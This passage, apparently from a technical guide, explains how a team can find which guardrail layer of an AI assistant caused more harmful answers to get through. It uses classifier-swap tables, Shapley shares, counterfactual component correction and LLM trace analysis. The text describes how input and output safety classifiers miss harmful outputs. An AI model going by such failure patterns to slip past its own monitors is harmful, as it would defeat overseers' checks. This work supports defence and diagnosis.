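| Old | Old | 5 |
| New | Old | 9 |
| Old | New | 10 |
| New | New | 18 |

Replacing only the input classifier with its new version adds 4 leaks, and replacing only the output classifier adds 5. These add up to 9 leaks, but the total rise is 13.

The other 4 leaks need both changes. With the old input classifier, 100 requests got through and the main model answered 20 of them harmfully. With the new one, 180 get through and, at the same rate, the main model answers 36 harmfully. The old output classifier misses 25% of harmful answers and the new one misses 50%:

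- 36 × 25% = 9
- 20 × 50% = 10
- 36 × 50% = 18

The new input classifier therefore leads to 16 extra harmful answers. The old output classifier would have missed 4 of these, and the new one misses 8. The additional 4 don't appear when only one classifier is swapped, because they leak only when the new input classifier lets the request in and the new output classifier misses the answer.

Each classifier has the same conditional miss rate in both of its rows, so their effects multiply. The new input classifier multiplies leaks by 1.8 and the new output classifier by 2, so together they raise leaks from 5 to 18 (5 × 1.8 × 2). If the last row had been 25, the team would have reason to suspect that the two changes interact. For example, the extra requests that the new input classifier lets through might lead to a kind of harmful answer that the new output classifier is especially bad at detecting.

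The apparent effect of each classifier also depends on which version of the application the team starts with. If it starts with the updated application and restores one old classifier at a time, restoring the input classifier reduces leaks by 8 and restoring the output classifier reduces them by 9. These reductions add up to 17, more than the total rise in leaks.

### Dividing the rise with Shapley shares

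The *Shapley value*, a method from game theory, divides a total fairly among contributors whose effects overlap or reinforce each other. A layer's share is the average of what it adds over every possible order of making the changes. The two classifiers allow only two orders:

| Order of changes | Leaks added by the input classifier | Leaks added by the output classifier | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
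| Input classifier first | 9 − 5 = 4 | 18 − 9 = 9 | 13 |
| Output classifier first | 18 − 10 = 8 | 10 − 5 = 5 | 13 |
| Average (Shapley share) | 6 | 7 | 13 |

The shares always add up to the total, whichever version the team starts from.

Shah uses Shapley values to divide responsibility for failures that need two faulty steps. Correcting either step alone prevents the failure, so each step appears fully responsible. Introducing either fault alone into a correct run causes no failure, so neither step appears responsible. In a simulated run with two such steps and a third that had no effect, Shah's tool gave shares of 0.44, 0.45 and about 0. The shares summed to 0.909, compared with a correct total of 0.91. This confirms that the calculation works when the answer is known, but Shah reports no accuracy figures for real applications.

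Each additional changed layer doubles the number of combinations to test. Three changed layers have 8 combinations and five have 32, and each combination may need thousands of requests. To avoid testing every combination, Shah estimates the shares from a random sample of orders. A team can also reduce the number of combinations by treating changes that depend on each other as one. For example, a new guard model that words its verdicts differently won't work with the old parsing code, so the team would swap the two together.

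A company can't swap the old version of a model back in if the supplier has withdrawn it after an update. It can still replay its recorded inputs through the current version and compare the new verdicts with the recorded ones, which is a good reason to keep traces from before anything went wrong.

The company should use the table of combinations, rather than Shapley shares, to choose which layer to repair. Restoring the old output classifier would reduce leaks from 18 to 9, whereas subtracting its Shapley share of 7 would give 11. Restoring only the old input classifier would leave 10. If the company can't accept more than 5 leaks, it has to restore both classifiers or find another repair, such as a stricter threshold.

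The shares also don't account for the side effects of a repair. The company may have adopted the new input classifier because it wrongly blocked fewer questions about harassment, and restoring the old one would bring those refusals back. With 1,000 requests, the difference between 9 leaks and 10 is also far too small to base the choice on.

### Estimating the effect of a repair before building it

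Restoring an old version shows what one available repair would do. In *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures*, Nushi, Kamar and colleagues (2016) found a way to estimate the effect of repairs that nobody had built yet. They studied a system that captioned images in three steps. A detector listed the objects and activities in the image, a language model turned those words into up to 500 possible captions without access to the image, and a ranker chose the best one.

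For 1,000 images, the researchers paid online workers to correct the output of one component at a time. For example, workers removed objects that weren't in the image from the detector's list. The researchers then ran the later steps as usual on the corrected output and had workers rate the final captions.

| Component that workers corrected | Satisfactory captions | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8% | – |
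| Detector | 68.0% | 10.2 points |
| Language model | 59.3% | 1.5 points |
| Ranker | 73.6% | 15.8 points |
| All three | 86.9% | 29.1 points |

Correcting the ranker helped more than improving the detector, which the system's designers had expected to help most. The separate gains total 27.5 points, close to the 29.1 points from correcting everything, so the components' effects were nearly additive on average, unlike those of the two classifiers in the HR example.

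Some corrections made the result worse, which the average does not show. Correcting only the detector's list of activities reduced the share of satisfactory captions from 57.8% to 57.1%. For one image, the detector had wrongly listed a computer. After workers corrected the list, the language model produced a caption about a person, because it rated a teddy bear wearing glasses as unlikely. Nushi and colleagues attribute such results to *entanglement*, in which the quality of one component's work depends on the others.

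The captioning system is outdated, but the method could help with false refusals. People could correct the HR assistant's input classifier's decision wherever it blocks a benign question, and the team could then run the rest of the application. If the main model refuses most of the same questions, improving the input classifier alone would prevent few false refusals.

The method is less useful for leaks, because a perfect version of any one layer would stop all of them. The team would learn more by correcting only some of a layer's mistakes. Nushi and colleagues also suggest this, since real repairs are rarely perfect. The full set of corrections for the 1,000 images cost $1,850, including the ratings.

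### Asking an LLM to find the cause

Reading traces takes time, so a team might want an LLM to do it. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, tested this on systems where several LLM agents work together on a task. They collected 184 failures from 127 systems, and three experts labelled the agent responsible for each failure and the step where it made the decisive mistake. The experts spent over 84 hours in total on the labelling and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels.

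The researchers then gave GPT-4o the logs in three ways: all at once, one step at a time, or by repeatedly asking it which half of the log contained the mistake. Giving it the whole log worked best for identifying the agent responsible, with an average accuracy of 53.5%. Going step by step worked best for finding the exact step, but its accuracy was only 14.2%. On the shorter logs, GPT-4o with the whole log found the right step less often than random guessing would have.

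The results were more useful in aggregate. For one system that failed often, all three methods correctly identified the agent that caused the most failures. A company might therefore use an LLM across hundreds of traces to find which layer needs attention, and replay individual failures to check their causes.

More complete traces help locate the cause. The logs in that study contained what each agent wrote, but not the full input it received. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) judged that for at least 21% of those failures, a developer couldn't reliably find the cause from the outputs alone. They assembled 220 new failures with full traces and measured the effect of removing parts of the traces. The results below are for an LLM agent that could search the trace.

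| Trace available to the agent | Correct component | Correct step |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 66% | 30% |
| Without the system's configuration and design | 57% | 23% |
| Without each step's input | 56% | 19% |
| Without either | 54% | 17% |

Letting the agent re-run the system to test its suspicions raised its accuracy at identifying the right step from 30.3% to 33.3%, and the right component from 65.9% to 66.7%. *ReCast* (2026) tested three newer models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, on both sets of failures. Working step by step, they still found the right step in only 11% to 32% of cases.

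These figures probably understate how well an LLM would do with guardrail traces. Some of the logs that Zhang and colleagues used had over 100 steps of free-form text, while the HR assistant's trace has only four steps, two of which are plain verdicts. The company also has a trace from before the update, which the LLMs in these studies didn't have.

That earlier trace is especially important for leaks, because every leak has got past every layer. Zhang and colleagues define a decisive mistake as one whose correction would have turned failure into success, and they choose the earliest if there are several. For a leak in the HR assistant, the earliest would always be the input classifier's mistake. Chen and colleagues instead blame the point where the system loses its last chance to recover, which would always be the output classifier. Neither rule depends on which layer the company changed,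 so the team has to compare the new version with the old one to find the cause of a regression.

Replay can also test an LLM's suggestion. *TelemetrySuffBench* (2026) describes two research tools that use replay. REFLECT applies a specific repair for each suspected cause and re-runs the system, while AgenTracer deliberately introduces faults to create failures with known causes. A guardrails team could also introduce a fault to check its own procedure. For example, it could raise the output classifier's threshold on a test copy of the application, give the failed cases to a colleague who doesn't know what changed, and see whether the traces and swaps lead the colleague to the right layer.
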